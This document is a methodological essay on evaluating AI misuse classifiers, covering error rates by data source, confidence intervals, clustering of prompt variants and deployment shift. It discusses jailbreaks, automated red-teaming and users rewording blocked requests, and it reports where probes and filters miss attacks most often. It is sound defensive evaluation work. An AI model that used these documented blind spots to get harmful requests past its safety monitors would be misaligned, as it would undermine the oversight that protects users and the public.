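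If most synthetic examples in a dataset are harmful, a classifier can also score well by recognizing synthetic text. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for risky exchanges between teenagers and chatbots. Its dataset combines 3,999 snippets of real conversations, of which 23% are unsafe, with 8,450 synthetic snippets, of which 79% are unsafe. A program that ignored the content and flagged every synthetic snippet would have a recall of 88%, a precision of 79% and an F1 of 0.83 on the full dataset. The trained YouthSafe classifier had a recall of 89%, a precision of 88% and an F1 of 0.88 on the test portion. There is no evidence that it relied on style, and its higher precision suggests that it learned more than that. Separate FNRs and FPRs for real and synthetic snippets could rule out a large contribution from style, but the pooled scores cannot.

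Synthetic data also has gaps in coverage. Yu and colleagues ended up with no synthetic examples for 13 of their 91 risk types, in some cases because the language models refused to write them. Those refusals affected some of the most serious risks, such as simulated child abuse.

Red-team logs record attempts by people or programs to get past a safeguard. They show what a determined adversary can achieve against a particular system, which ordinary user traffic may never reveal. Error rates measured on these logs are hard to interpret without knowing how the testers selected the attempts. If a log keeps only the attempts that an earlier classifier missed, that classifier's FNR on the log is 100% by construction. If the developer then trains a new classifier on part of the log, the new classifier's FNR on the rest may be close to zero, because one tester often tries many variations of an idea,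 and these can end up in both parts.

Known attacks can also be easier to recognise than plainly worded requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that some specialised filters recognised familiar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) but missed direct questions. One of these filters, LLM Guard, caught at most 3.3% of direct harmful requests in each of 11 categories, a weakness that a test made only of known jailbreaks would not have revealed.

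User logs have a great advantage because nobody wrote them for a test, but they are still a selected sample. Yu and colleagues' real snippets came from 344 conversations by 15 young people, who chose which parts to share and may well have withheld the most sensitive ones. The snippets are also far from independent, because parts of one conversation ended up in both training and test data unless the split kept each conversation whole. The confirmed harmful requests in AI companies' logs are also a selected sample, because an existing check caught most of them.

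### Ordinary prompts and hard negatives

Benign examples need the same scrutiny. For its test of ordinary short prompts, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used only coding prompts, drawn from the traffic of a different Google product than the one that supplied the training traffic. Using a different product avoids some of the optimistic bias of a random split. However, the resulting FPR of 0.7% applies only to coding prompts from one product, and the probe might flag other requests, such as those for recipes, less often.

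Developers often treat random traffic as benign without reading it. This is reasonable if harmful requests are much rarer than false flags. At the 0.001% prevalence used in the earlier examples, counting harmful requests as benign would hardly change an FPR of 0.1%. But it would greatly change an FPR near 0.001%, because many of the apparent false flags could be correct.

Hard negatives test whether the classifier applies the policy or only detects the topic. The selected Gemini probe flagged 6.71% of the short hard negatives, almost ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to act as a classifier, flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives and 0.3% of ordinary prompts. The hard-negative rate matters more to security professionals because it is closer to what they will experience, but it would badly overstate the rate of false flags across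 the whole service, where such requests are uncommon.

Hard negatives are most useful when the people who wrote the attacks also write them. Kramár and colleagues had the same experts generate both the harmful and the benign multi-turn conversations. A probe cannot easily separate those conversations by who wrote them, so it has to use their content.

### Nine sources in the Gemini evaluation

The Gemini paper is a good model for reporting by source because it gives separate results for four benign sources and five attack sources. The table shows FPRs for the benign sources and FNRs for the attack sources for two probes. The first is the design the researchers selected for further experiments, and the second is a plain "attention probe", an earlier design that learns which parts of a prompt to weigh most.

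| Source | Origin | In training? | Selected probe | Plain attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benign (FPR)* | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | User traffic and Gemini training data | Yes | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives | Experts | Yes | 6.71% | 10.07% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic | Yes | 11.48% | 3.28% |
| Long ordinary prompts | User traffic plus public code | No | 1.23% | 0.0% |
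| *Attacks (FNR)* | | | | |
| Short attacks | Experts | Yes | 8.58% | 9.98% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic | Yes | 26.25% | 35.91% |
| Long attacks | Built from short harmful requests | No | 3.03% | 87.88% |
| Known jailbreaks | Built from the short attacks | No | 2.41% | 2.40% |
| Automated red-teaming | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the short attacks | No | 42.46% | 43.39% |

A developer who tested only short attacks would have seen little difference between the probes. On long attacks, the plain probe missed 87.88% and the selected probe missed 3.03%. But the selected probe flagged more than three times as many multi-turn hard negatives as the plain probe did.

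Whether a source was in the training data does not predict the error rate well. The selected probe handled long attacks better than short ones, although it had trained on no long prompts. It missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, although that type was in training. The appendix lists only 41 multi-turn attacks among 3,175 training prompts, so a "yes" in the third column can mean very little training data.

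The attack sources are also less separate than the nine rows suggest. The known jailbreaks and the automated red-teaming prompts are both reworked versions of the short attacks. The jailbreak set has about 17,000 test prompts, but they all derive from a few hundred original requests, so the set covers a much wider range of wording than of subject matter. The selected probe had a lower FNR on the jailbreaks than on the short attacks they were made from, perhaps because known jailbreaks have recognisable features of their own. If so, the low FNR would not carry over to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

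It is unclear whether the published results on long attacks come from data cleaned of leakage. According to an appendix, the researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they matched requests in the short training data, leaving 436. Another table in the same appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set. The published results cannot come from a set of that size, because no whole number of misses out of 1,718 gives the plain probe's rate of 87.88%. Both probes' rates on long attacks fit a test set of 231 prompts, with 7 misses for the selected probe and 203 for the plain one. If so, the results probably come from the cleaned data, but the set is small. Printing the number of misses beside each percentage would have settled this.

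### How pooling hides the differences

Suppose a developer tests the selected probe on a mixture of short attacks and automated red-teaming prompts and publishes one FNR. The result depends on the mixture:

| Short attacks | Automated red-teaming | Pooled FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 35.7% |
| 0% | 100% | 42.5% |

The probe and its threshold are the same in every row. A developer could halve the published FNR by collecting more short attacks, even though the probe would be no better. This could happen without any intent to mislead if short attacks were easier to get.

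The pooled FNR for all five attack sources depends on how they are weighted. Counting every prompt equally gives about 4%, while averaging the five source rates gives 16.5%. The first figure mostly reflects performance on known jailbreaks. Going by the sizes in the appendix, these are more than 80% of the attack prompts, because a program can generate them in bulk. The second figure assumes that all five kinds of attack matter equally, and neither weighting is based on knowledge of what attackers actually send.

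Papers often summarise results across test sets with an average weighted by sample size. *ConsisGuard* (2026), for instance, tests a safety classifier on ten public benchmark sets and reports this average alongside the F1 for each set. The separate scores are useful, but in the average, a benchmark counts for more simply because its creators made it larger.

A pooled error rate is meaningful if the test set contains each kind of request in the same proportion as live traffic. For harmful requests those proportions are usually unknown, so a report should give the rates by source first. If it also gives a pooled rate, it should state the share of test examples from each source.

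### The paper's single weighted error

Kramár and colleagues used the weighted error described earlier as a single number for ranking 16 classifiers. They say they weight false flags so heavily because harmful requests are very rare and because they want the classifier almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, though they accept an occasional flag on a hard negative.

The printed equation appears to apply the weights of 50, 5 and 2 to each source separately. For the selected probe, that would give 4.24%, but the paper reports 2.64%. The published totals come out, allowing for rounding, if one first averages the error rates within each group:

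weighted error = (50 × average FPR on ordinary prompts + 2 × average FPR on hard negatives + 5 × average FNR on attacks) ÷ 57

For the selected probe, the three averages are 0.97%, 9.1% and 16.5%, and their weighted average is 2.62%. The same method reproduces the totals in Appendix K, where the attack weight is 1 and the divisor is 53.

The 50-to-5 weights penalize the false-flag rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but the number of false flags that equals one missed attack depends on prevalence, which the paper does not state. At a prevalence of 0.001%, one missed attack is as bad as about 10,000 false flags on ordinary prompts, which is a defensible trade for many services. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it is as bad as only about 100 false flags.

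The researchers first set the attack weight to 1, saw very high false-negative rates, and changed it to 5 (Appendix K). The table compares the results for three classifiers, showing the paper's weighted error totals with each classifier's rank in brackets.

| | Total, attack weight 5 | Total, attack weight 1 | FNR on automated red-teaming, weight 5 | FNR on automated red-teaming, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
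| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% (1st) | 1.32% (8th) | 20.65% | 20.65% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% (6th) | 0.88% (2nd) | 42.46% | 69.61% |
| Plain attention probe | 3.53% (9th) | 0.94% (3rd) | 43.39% | 47.56% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same decisions in both columns but fell from first place to eighth. The selected probe's total dropped by two-thirds even though it missed far more attacks, because the lower weight favoured a stricter threshold and made each miss count for less. With an attack weight of 1, the plain attention probe ranked third despite missing 92.21% of long attacks.

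Even at the final weight of 5, the weighted error can stay low when a classifier fails badly on one source. If the selected probe missed every automated red-teaming prompt, its weighted error would rise by only about one percentage point, to 3.65%, and it would still rank ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Weighted error is a reasonable way to choose between designs, provided that someone also checks the individual error rates for failures that are unacceptable whatever the average. The researchers deserve credit for publishing those rates and the results under the weights they abandoned.

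According to the paper's overview of its datasets, the validation data used to set the threshold contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The other seven sources had no influence on the threshold, which makes them a fairer test. But some of the misses on multi-turn or automated red-teaming prompts might have occurred because the threshold was suited to short prompts.

### Source and harm category

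An example's source is where it came from, and its harm category is its subject, such as privacy or self-harm. Developers often break down results by only one of these and leave readers to assume that the breakdown covers the other. The Gemini paper has nine sources but only one harm category, cyber misuse, so its results don't show how the same probe designs would handle other requests, such as those about biological weapons.

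In *YouthSafe*, by contrast, Yu and colleagues report the share of unsafe snippets that their classifier missed in each category, without separating real snippets from synthetic ones. It missed 17% for developmental, social and learning harm, 16% for privacy, 12% for self-harm, grooming and mental health, and 4% for misinformation and bad advice. The test set contains 797 real snippets and 2,124 synthetic ones.

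The mix of sources differs between categories, which can distort the comparison between them. Across the full dataset, about 94% of the privacy examples are synthetic, compared with 76% of the self-harm examples. Suppose a classifier missed 5% of synthetic examples and 40% of real ones in both categories. Its FNR would be 7.1% for privacy and 13.4% for self-harm. It would seem almost twice as bad at detecting self-harm requests, but only because a larger share of the self-harm examples are real.

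The same problem affects the paper's test of its training data. Leaving the synthetic snippets out of training reduced recall from 89% to 67%, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that synthetic examples help the classifier detect rare risks. They may be right, but nearly three-quarters of the test set is also synthetic, and training on synthetic examples should help most on that part. Recall on the 797 real snippets would show whether it also helps on real data.

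Counts by source also help readers catch mistakes. According to the paper's text, the training set contains all 8,450 synthetic snippets in the dataset, although 2,124 of them are supposed to be in the test set. If that were true, the leakage would be serious. But the figure is probably a misprint, because the category table splits the 43 synthetic examples of identity abuse into 34 for training and 9 for testing.

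A request's category can matter as much as its source. GPT-4 caught 100% of Mariaccia and colleagues' direct harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but 30% of those asking for expert advice. Some of that gap may be a disagreement over whether a request for advice is harmful. A developer deploying GPT-4 as a weapons filter would still want the figure for weapons requests, and would have little use for an average over 11 categories.

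Reporting every combination of source and category is often impractical, because many combinations would have too few examples to support a rate. Splitting results by both is worthwhile when the mix of sources differs noticeably between categories, when error rates differ sharply between sources, or when a category is serious enough that the operator will make a separate decision about it. A developer might therefore split the weapons category into expert-written, synthetic and red-team prompts, and leave milder categories pooled.

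Where a cell has too few examples for a reliable rate, the developer can print the raw counts. Empty cells should be shown too. All nine identity-abuse examples in the YouthSafe test set are synthetic because the real conversations contained none, so the table should list the classifier's FNR for that category on real conversations as unknown.

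## How many examples an error rate needs

Breaking results down by source leaves fewer examples behind each error rate, so chance affects each rate more. In LatchBio's test, Llama Guard 4 caught 25 of 33 red-team tasks, or 76%. With 33 different tasks of the same kind, it might easily have caught 21 or 29. The 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 59% to 87%, which corresponds to an FNR of about 13% to 41%.

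A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. The true rate is the classifier's error rate on an unlimited supply of examples from the same source. The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of test examples. The measured rate can be misleading even when the interval is narrow if the labels are wrong or the source is unlike live traffic.

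### The usual formula and its failure near zero

Most published intervals use the normal approximation. If *r* is the observed error rate and *n* is the number of examples, the 95% interval is

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

This interval works well with thousands of examples and a rate far from 0% and 100%. It fails for a good classifier on a small test set. If the classifier misses nothing, *r* is 0 and the interval has no width, which would mean that the true error rate is certainly 0. With 1 miss in 30, the interval runs from −3.1% to 9.8%, although an error rate can't be negative.

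Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 examples, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%, and the intervals do much worse when the true rate is close to either limit. If the true FNR is 1%, a test with 100 harmful requests has a 37% chance of containing no misses. The interval then shrinks to the single point 0%, which excludes the true rate, so the intervals can contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

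The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result, using the amount of random variation that each candidate rate would produce. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*r* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its upper limit is the true miss rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of producing the observed number of misses or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of producing that number or more. The table compares the three methods, with Llama Guard 4's 8 misses in the last row.

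| Misses | Observed FNR | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% |
| 1 of 30 | 3.3% | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 16.7% | 0.1% to 17.2% |
| 8 of 33 | 24.2% | 9.6% to 38.9% | 12.8% to 41.0% | 11.1% to 42.3% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters misses + 1 and catches + 1. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. The extra width is useful in a safety claim, though, because Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, while Wilson's coverage falls below 95% for some rates. The difference is small enough that developers can use either method, provided they say which one they used.

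A confidence bound takes little space to report. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) reports that a language model used as a second check flagged 83.7% of 49 adversarial prompts, and gives the Wilson lower bound, 71%, next to that figure.

Summary figures that combine several rates also need intervals. For balanced accuracy, a developer can draw thousands of pairs of values from the beta distributions for recall and for the share of benign requests allowed through, then average each pair. The spread of those averages gives the interval. Llama Guard 4 has the highest balanced accuracy of the six classifiers, at 60%, but its interval runs from roughly 49% to 70%, so the test is too small to rule out that it performs no better than chance.

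### When there are no misses

A clean result allows a simpler calculation. If the examples are independent, the chance that *n* harmful requests produce no misses is (1 − FNR)ⁿ. The highest FNR that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − FNR)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − FNR) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − FNR) is close to −FNR, so the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

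With no misses in 30 examples, the upper limit on the FNR is therefore 10% by the rule of three, or 9.5% by the exact equation. The upper limits in the table above are higher because those intervals split the 5% risk of error between both ends, while the rule of three puts all of it at the upper end. A one-sided limit suits a claim that the FNR is below some figure.

A developer needs 299 harmful examples with no misses to show an FNR below 1%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of expert-written biology prompts, but only 249 of them are dangerous enough that a model should refuse them no matter who asks. A model that refused all 249 could still have a true FNR of 1.2% on prompts of that kind.

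The same arithmetic applies to false flags. Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged no benign prompts in its test with the NNSA, but the published percentages imply that only about 80 of the roughly 300 prompts were benign. Finding no false flags in 80 prompts is compatible with an FPR of almost 4%, which would mean more than 350,000 false flags in 10 million benign requests. The real rate is probably far lower, but 80 prompts are too few to show that. Showing an FPR below 0.1% takes 2,995 benign examples with no false flags.

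### Sample sizes for a report by source

The table gives the number of harmful examples a developer needs from each source to show, with 95% confidence, that the FNR is below a given ceiling. The last column is the total for five sources if the classifier misses nothing.

| Ceiling on the FNR | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | Five sources, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 145 |
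| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 295 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 14,975 |

Splitting each source into four harm categories would quadruple the totals again. This is why most reports can support a ceiling of 5% or 10% for each source, but not 1%.

The developer has to choose the sample size before the test. Someone who starts with 299 examples, sees a miss, and extends the set to 473 has given the classifier two chances to pass.

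The numbers in the "no misses" column are also minimums, and a good classifier tested on so few examples will often miss at least one and fail the test. If the true FNR is 0.5%, half the ceiling in the 1% row, the chance of no misses in 299 examples is only 22%. Even at a true FNR of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer who expects an FNR near 0.5% should plan for several misses and collect well over 628 examples.

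The width of the interval matters when the aim is to measure a rate rather than to show that it is below a ceiling. With 10 misses in 100 examples, the Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. With 100 misses in 1,000, it runs from 8.3% to 12.0%. Halving the width takes about four times as many examples.

Small samples can also make two classifiers look more different than they are. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the selected probe flagged 11.48% of multi-turn hard negatives and the plain attention probe flagged 3.28%. All the published rates for those hard negatives are consistent with a set of 61 conversations, which would make the counts 7 and 2. The Wilson intervals for those counts overlap, at 5.7% to 21.8% and 0.9% to 11.2%.

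The overlap doesn't settle whether the probes differ, because both read the same conversations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two systems example by example, which removes the variation that comes from some examples being harder for both. Suppose the selected probe flagged the same two conversations as the plain probe and five more. All five disagreements would then be in the same direction, which happens one time in 16 when two classifiers are equally prone to false flags. That suggests a difference, but it is too weak a basis for choosing a probe.

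### Variants of the same prompt

Every calculation so far assumes that the examples are independent. Ten rewordings of one request are not, because a classifier that misses one of them will probably miss others. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent examples that would carry the same information, is then smaller than the number of prompts. If each original request has *m* variants and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then

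effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

In this example, a classifier misses none of 300 harmful prompts, which are ten variants of each of 30 requests. The upper limits below are approximate because they come from applying the zero-miss equation to the effective sample size.

| Correlation within a group | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
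| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

With no misses, the data can't be used to estimate the correlation, so the developer has to assume a value or take one from a similar test. The cautious choice is to count the 30 requests.

When there are some misses, the developer can estimate the effect directly. Miller uses the clustered standard error:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + *S* ÷ *n*²)

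*S* is the sum, over every ordered pair of different examples in the same group, of the product of the two examples' deviations from the average outcome. If outcomes within groups are unrelated, *S* is close to zero. Miller calculated the ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On MGSM, which translates each maths question into several languages and so resembles a set of prompt variants, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05, equivalent to losing almost nine-tenths of the sample. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10, so a developer can't assume a standard correction.

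Another way to get an interval is to resample by group, also known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. Label every example with its group, such as the original request behind it.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all the examples in each group, and count a group twice if it comes up twice.
3. Calculate the error rate on the resulting set.
4. Repeat the draw about 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

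Resampling separately within each source keeps the mix of sources fixed. Resampling fails when there are no misses, since every draw then gives an FNR of zero, and it is unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with at most 100 examples, only intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group reached their stated coverage. Bootstrap intervals and those based on clustered standard errors fell short. Developers can use existing software for clustered results, such as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026).

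Testing on many variants of the same request can make an error rate look more precise than it is. The Gemini paper's jailbreak set contains about 17,000 reworked versions of the short attacks. If these prompts were independent, the interval around the selected probe's 2.41% FNR would be 2.2% to 2.6%. But the published rates on the short attacks are consistent with a set of only 431, and an effective sample of that size would give an interval of 1.3% to 4.3%. The correct width is probably between these two, depending on how similarly the probe treats variants of one request.

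The jailbreak prompts also form groups by jailbreak, because the researchers applied the same list of jailbreaks to every attack. If the counts above are right, that list has about 40 entries, so the sample size for estimating how the probe would handle a jailbreak outside the list is closer to 40 than to 17,000.

Repeated runs of the same task are also a form of clustering. LatchBio correctly kept its sample at 33 by taking the majority verdict over three runs of each task. If it had counted 75 catches in 99 runs instead, the interval for Llama Guard 4's recall would have narrowed from 59–87% to 66–83% with no new tasks. Prompts can also be grouped by author. Fifteen experts wrote SecureBio's prompts, and a classifier may do consistently worse on one expert's style. Miller advises reporting the number of groups beside the number of examples.

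### Choosing the threshold or the version on the test data

An interval can have the right width and still be in the wrong place. If a developer picks a setting because it did well on the test set, part of its success there is luck that will not carry over to new examples.

If a developer with 30 harmful examples sets the threshold just below their lowest score, the measured FNR is 0% however bad the classifier is. A new harmful request from the same source has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring lower than all 30, so the average FNR at a threshold set this way is 3.2%. In this simple case, the exact zero-miss equation still gives a valid upper limit of 9.5%. No simple correction applies once the developer tunes the threshold to balance misses against false flags, or also tries several prompts and training recipes. Developers can avoid the problem by making all these choices on validation data and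 using the test set only once.

This bias matters less when the classifier does badly despite it. LatchBio looked for Shieldstral's best threshold on the same 73 tasks it reported results on, which favours the classifier, but even that threshold did no better than flagging nothing.

Kramár and colleagues also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, or "seeds", and kept the version that did best on validation data. For the plain attention probe, the paper reports a weighted test error of 3.5% for the version they kept and 1.8% for the version that did best on the test data. For the selected probe, the figures were 2.6% and 2.2%. Choosing versions on the test data would have roughly halved the plain probe's published error and ranked it above the selected probe.

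Some of that gap may reflect real skill rather than luck. The validation data covered only two of the nine sources, so it may have been poor at identifying versions that handle the other seven well. The paper suggests that a better validation mix might help. Separating skill from luck would take another test set that wasn't used to choose the version.

Each of the paper's error bars also covers only one of two kinds of uncertainty. The bars for the probes show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions and kept the best, while the bars for Gemini 2.5 Flash show the uncertainty from a finite test set. The paper explains this difference, but a reader who compares the bars on its chart is still comparing two different quantities.

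### The worst of ten sources

When a report lists error rates by source, readers look for the worst one, but that rate is partly due to chance. Suppose a classifier has a true FNR of 10% on each of ten sources, and each source has 50 harmful examples. The classifier will miss an average of 5 examples per source, but the counts will vary. On average, the worst source will have an observed FNR of about 17% and the best about 4%. In 45% of such tests, at least one source will have an observed FNR of 18% or more.

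A developer who sees 18% might spend months fixing a weakness that does not exist, then retest and credit the fix when the rate drops back towards 10%. Retesting the worst source on new examples before changing anything is an easy way to check whether the weakness is real. If a source was chosen because it was the worst of ten, a 99.5% confidence interval is more suitable than a 95% one, because if the sources are independent, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one of ten 95% intervals misses the true rate.

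Partial pooling corrects the individual estimates by moving each source's rate towards the average, and it moves small samples further. In a common version,

estimated FNR = (misses + *d* × average FNR) ÷ (*n* + *d*)

where *d* is larger when the sources are more alike. It acts like *d* extra examples that have the average error rate. With an average of 10% and a *d* of 50, a source with 9 misses in 50 drops from 18% to 14%. A source with 90 misses in 500 has the same observed rate, but its estimate only drops to 17.3%, because there is much more evidence that it is worse than average.

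The developer can estimate *d* from the spread of the rates. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model with this structure for grouped questions, and it can also give an estimate for each group. A developer who expects the sources to be similar would need to change the model's default settings, because they assume a *d* of around 1 and make a value like 50 practically impossible.

Pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, nobody had a reason to expect one source to be harder than another. That is plausible for ten batches of prompts from ten similar experts, but false for a mixture of plain requests and automated red-teaming. When sources differ widely, pooling changes their estimated rates less, which partly limits the error from a false assumption. For example, a rough fit to the selected Gemini probe's five attack sources gives a *d* of about 4, which would move its FNR on automated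 red-teaming only from 42.46% to 42.2%.

The risk is greatest for a new source with few examples. If the other sources support a *d* of 50 and an average miss rate of 10%, a new source with 4 misses in 10 gets an estimate of 15%. That may be the best guess for an ordinary batch, but it could hide a serious weakness that people trying to get past the classifier would exploit. A developer who publishes pooled estimates should print the raw counts next to them and leave a source out of the pool if there was reason to expect the classifier to do badly on it.

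### Why benign traffic is easier

A service can collect a million ordinary requests in a short time, and with that many the sampling uncertainty is small. If the classifier flags 500 of a million requests, the flag rate is 0.05%, with a 95% interval from about 0.046% to 0.055%, or within about a tenth of the rate. For rare events, this relative margin depends almost entirely on the number of flags. It is roughly 1.96 ÷ √flags, so 100 flags give about ±20% and 10,000 give about ±2%.

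Measuring an FNR of 5% to within a tenth of its value as well would take about 7,300 independent harmful requests. At a prevalence of 0.001%, collecting that many would mean finding every harmful request among 730 million requests. A report can therefore give a false-flag rate to two significant figures while its FNR is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Printing both rates to the same number of decimal places hides this difference in precision.

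Clustering affects benign traffic too, because one user with an automated job can send thousands of nearly identical requests. If the 500 flags came from 50 users with ten flags each, and each user's flags had a single cause, the margin would be about ±28% instead of ±9%. The developer should then resample by user. A million requests usually come from enough users for this to work well.

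## When a test-set rate can be expected to hold

Collecting more examples from a source narrows the confidence interval, but it does not help if live requests differ from that source.

The FNR holds on live traffic if the harmful requests there have the same distribution as those in the test set, and the FPR holds if the same is true of the benign requests. This means that each kind of request, down to subject, language, wording and length, makes up the same share of its group in both places. A fixed classifier makes the same decision on the same text, so if the texts have the same distribution, the decisions do too.

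This condition is stricter than necessary. The FNR holds as long as the same share of harmful requests scores below the threshold in live traffic as in the test set. If live requests contain more spelling mistakes than test requests, the FNR still holds as long as the mistakes don't push scores across the threshold.

The condition can also hold for one kind of prompt and not the other. A developer who takes benign prompts from last month's traffic and harmful ones from a few experts has good reason to trust the false positive rate but much less reason to trust the false negative rate.

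*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that when only prevalence changes, a fixed model's internal representations keep the same distribution within each class, so a test set with extra harmful examples can still give the right false negative and false positive rates.

The flag rate and precision do change with prevalence. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) derives a linear relationship between flag rate and prevalence, with a slope of recall minus FPR, and a nonlinear one between precision and prevalence. If prevalence rises tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, the example classifier's flag rate rises only from 0.101% to 0.109%, but its precision rises from 0.94% to 8.7%.

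### How the match fails

A classifier's false positive rate (FPR) can change when the mix of benign requests changes. Suppose a chemical weapons classifier flags 2% of chemistry homework and 0.05% of other benign requests. If homework grows from 1% to 5% of benign traffic at exam time, the FPR roughly doubles, from 0.07% to 0.15%, although the classifier still flags each kind of request at the same rate. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes the general case, in which changing the proportions inside a class changes the distribution of the whole class, even when each kind within it stays the same.

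A test-set FNR gives direct evidence only about the kinds of request in the test. If the test is entirely in English, the classifier could catch most harmful requests in Korean or miss them all, and the reported FNR would be the same.

A test-set error rate can mislead when the labels don't mean what the developer takes them to mean. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, examined two popular datasets for training chat models, each of which pairs a "chosen" reply with a "rejected" one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen reply is only the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, the rejected reply may just be less helpful. A language model acting as judge classed 82.2% of the chosen replies in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected replies in HH-RLHF as safe. If the judge is right and a developer used PKU-SafeRLHF's chosen replies as benign test examples, a classifier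 that misses 5% of unsafe replies and flags 0.1% of safe ones would appear to have a false positive rate of about 78%.

A label's meaning can also change when a developer revises the policy, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology classifier. An error rate computed from the old labels then measures errors against a policy that no longer applies.

**Change over time.** Leong notes that safety classifiers rely on future inputs resembling those used for calibration, but language drifts even when nobody is trying to evade detection. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the drop goes unnoticed until someone labels recent requests. Several changes can also happen at once. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common in flu season while mutations and vaccines alter its symptoms.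 Correcting only for prevalence would then give the wrong result.

A test-set rate may not hold when users reword blocked requests, because the classifier's blocks then change the traffic. Suppose 100 users each want help with something harmful, the classifier misses 10% of first attempts, and every blocked user rewords the request and tries again, up to two more times. If the classifier also misses 10% of the rewordings, the FNR per request stays at 10%, but 27 of the 100 users eventually get a request through. If it misses 30% of the rewordings, 56 users get through and the FNR per request rises to 22%. A test set written before deployment cannot include real users' reactions to this classifier's blocks. Benign users also reword blocked requests, so the FPR can change too.

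### Combining the rates from several sources

A developer with a separate FNR for each source can calculate what the live FNR would be under any assumed mix. If live traffic contains *H* harmful requests and a share *w* of them resembles a given source, the classifier misses *H* × *w* × (that source's FNR) of those requests. Adding up the misses over all sources and dividing by *H* gives

live FNR = *w*₁ × FNR₁ + *w*₂ × FNR₂ + … + *w*ₖ × FNRₖ

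Each share is a fraction of the live harmful requests, and the shares must add up to 1. As above, "resembles" means that the live requests assigned to a source are distributed like that source's test examples.

The overall false negative rate (FNR) is a weighted average of the rates for each attack source, so it can't fall outside their range. The selected Gemini probe's FNRs ran from 2.41% on known jailbreaks to 42.46% on automated red-teaming. If every live attack resembled attacks from one of the five tested sources, the live FNR would be between those two figures, apart from sampling error.

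The same formula works for the FPR, and the shares it needs are much easier to estimate. If 1% of a service's benign requests resemble the short hard negatives (6.71% flagged) and the rest resemble the short ordinary prompts (0.7% flagged), the selected probe's FPR is 0.76%. If the share resembling hard negatives is instead 50%, for a customer whose staff are security researchers, the FPR is 3.7%. An operator can estimate this share by having reviewers sort a random sample of live requests, because nearly all live requests are benign.

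#### When some misuse resembles no tested source

Let *u* be the share of live harmful requests that resemble none of the tested sources, and let *F* be the FNR on the rest. The classifier might catch all of the unfamiliar requests or none of them, so

(1 − *u*) × *F* ≤ live FNR ≤ (1 − *u*) × *F* + *u*

If *F* is 10% and *u* is 20%, the live FNR is between 8% and 28%. The table gives the bounds for other values.

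| *u* | *F* = 10% | *F* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 9.5% to 14.5% | 0.95% to 5.95% |
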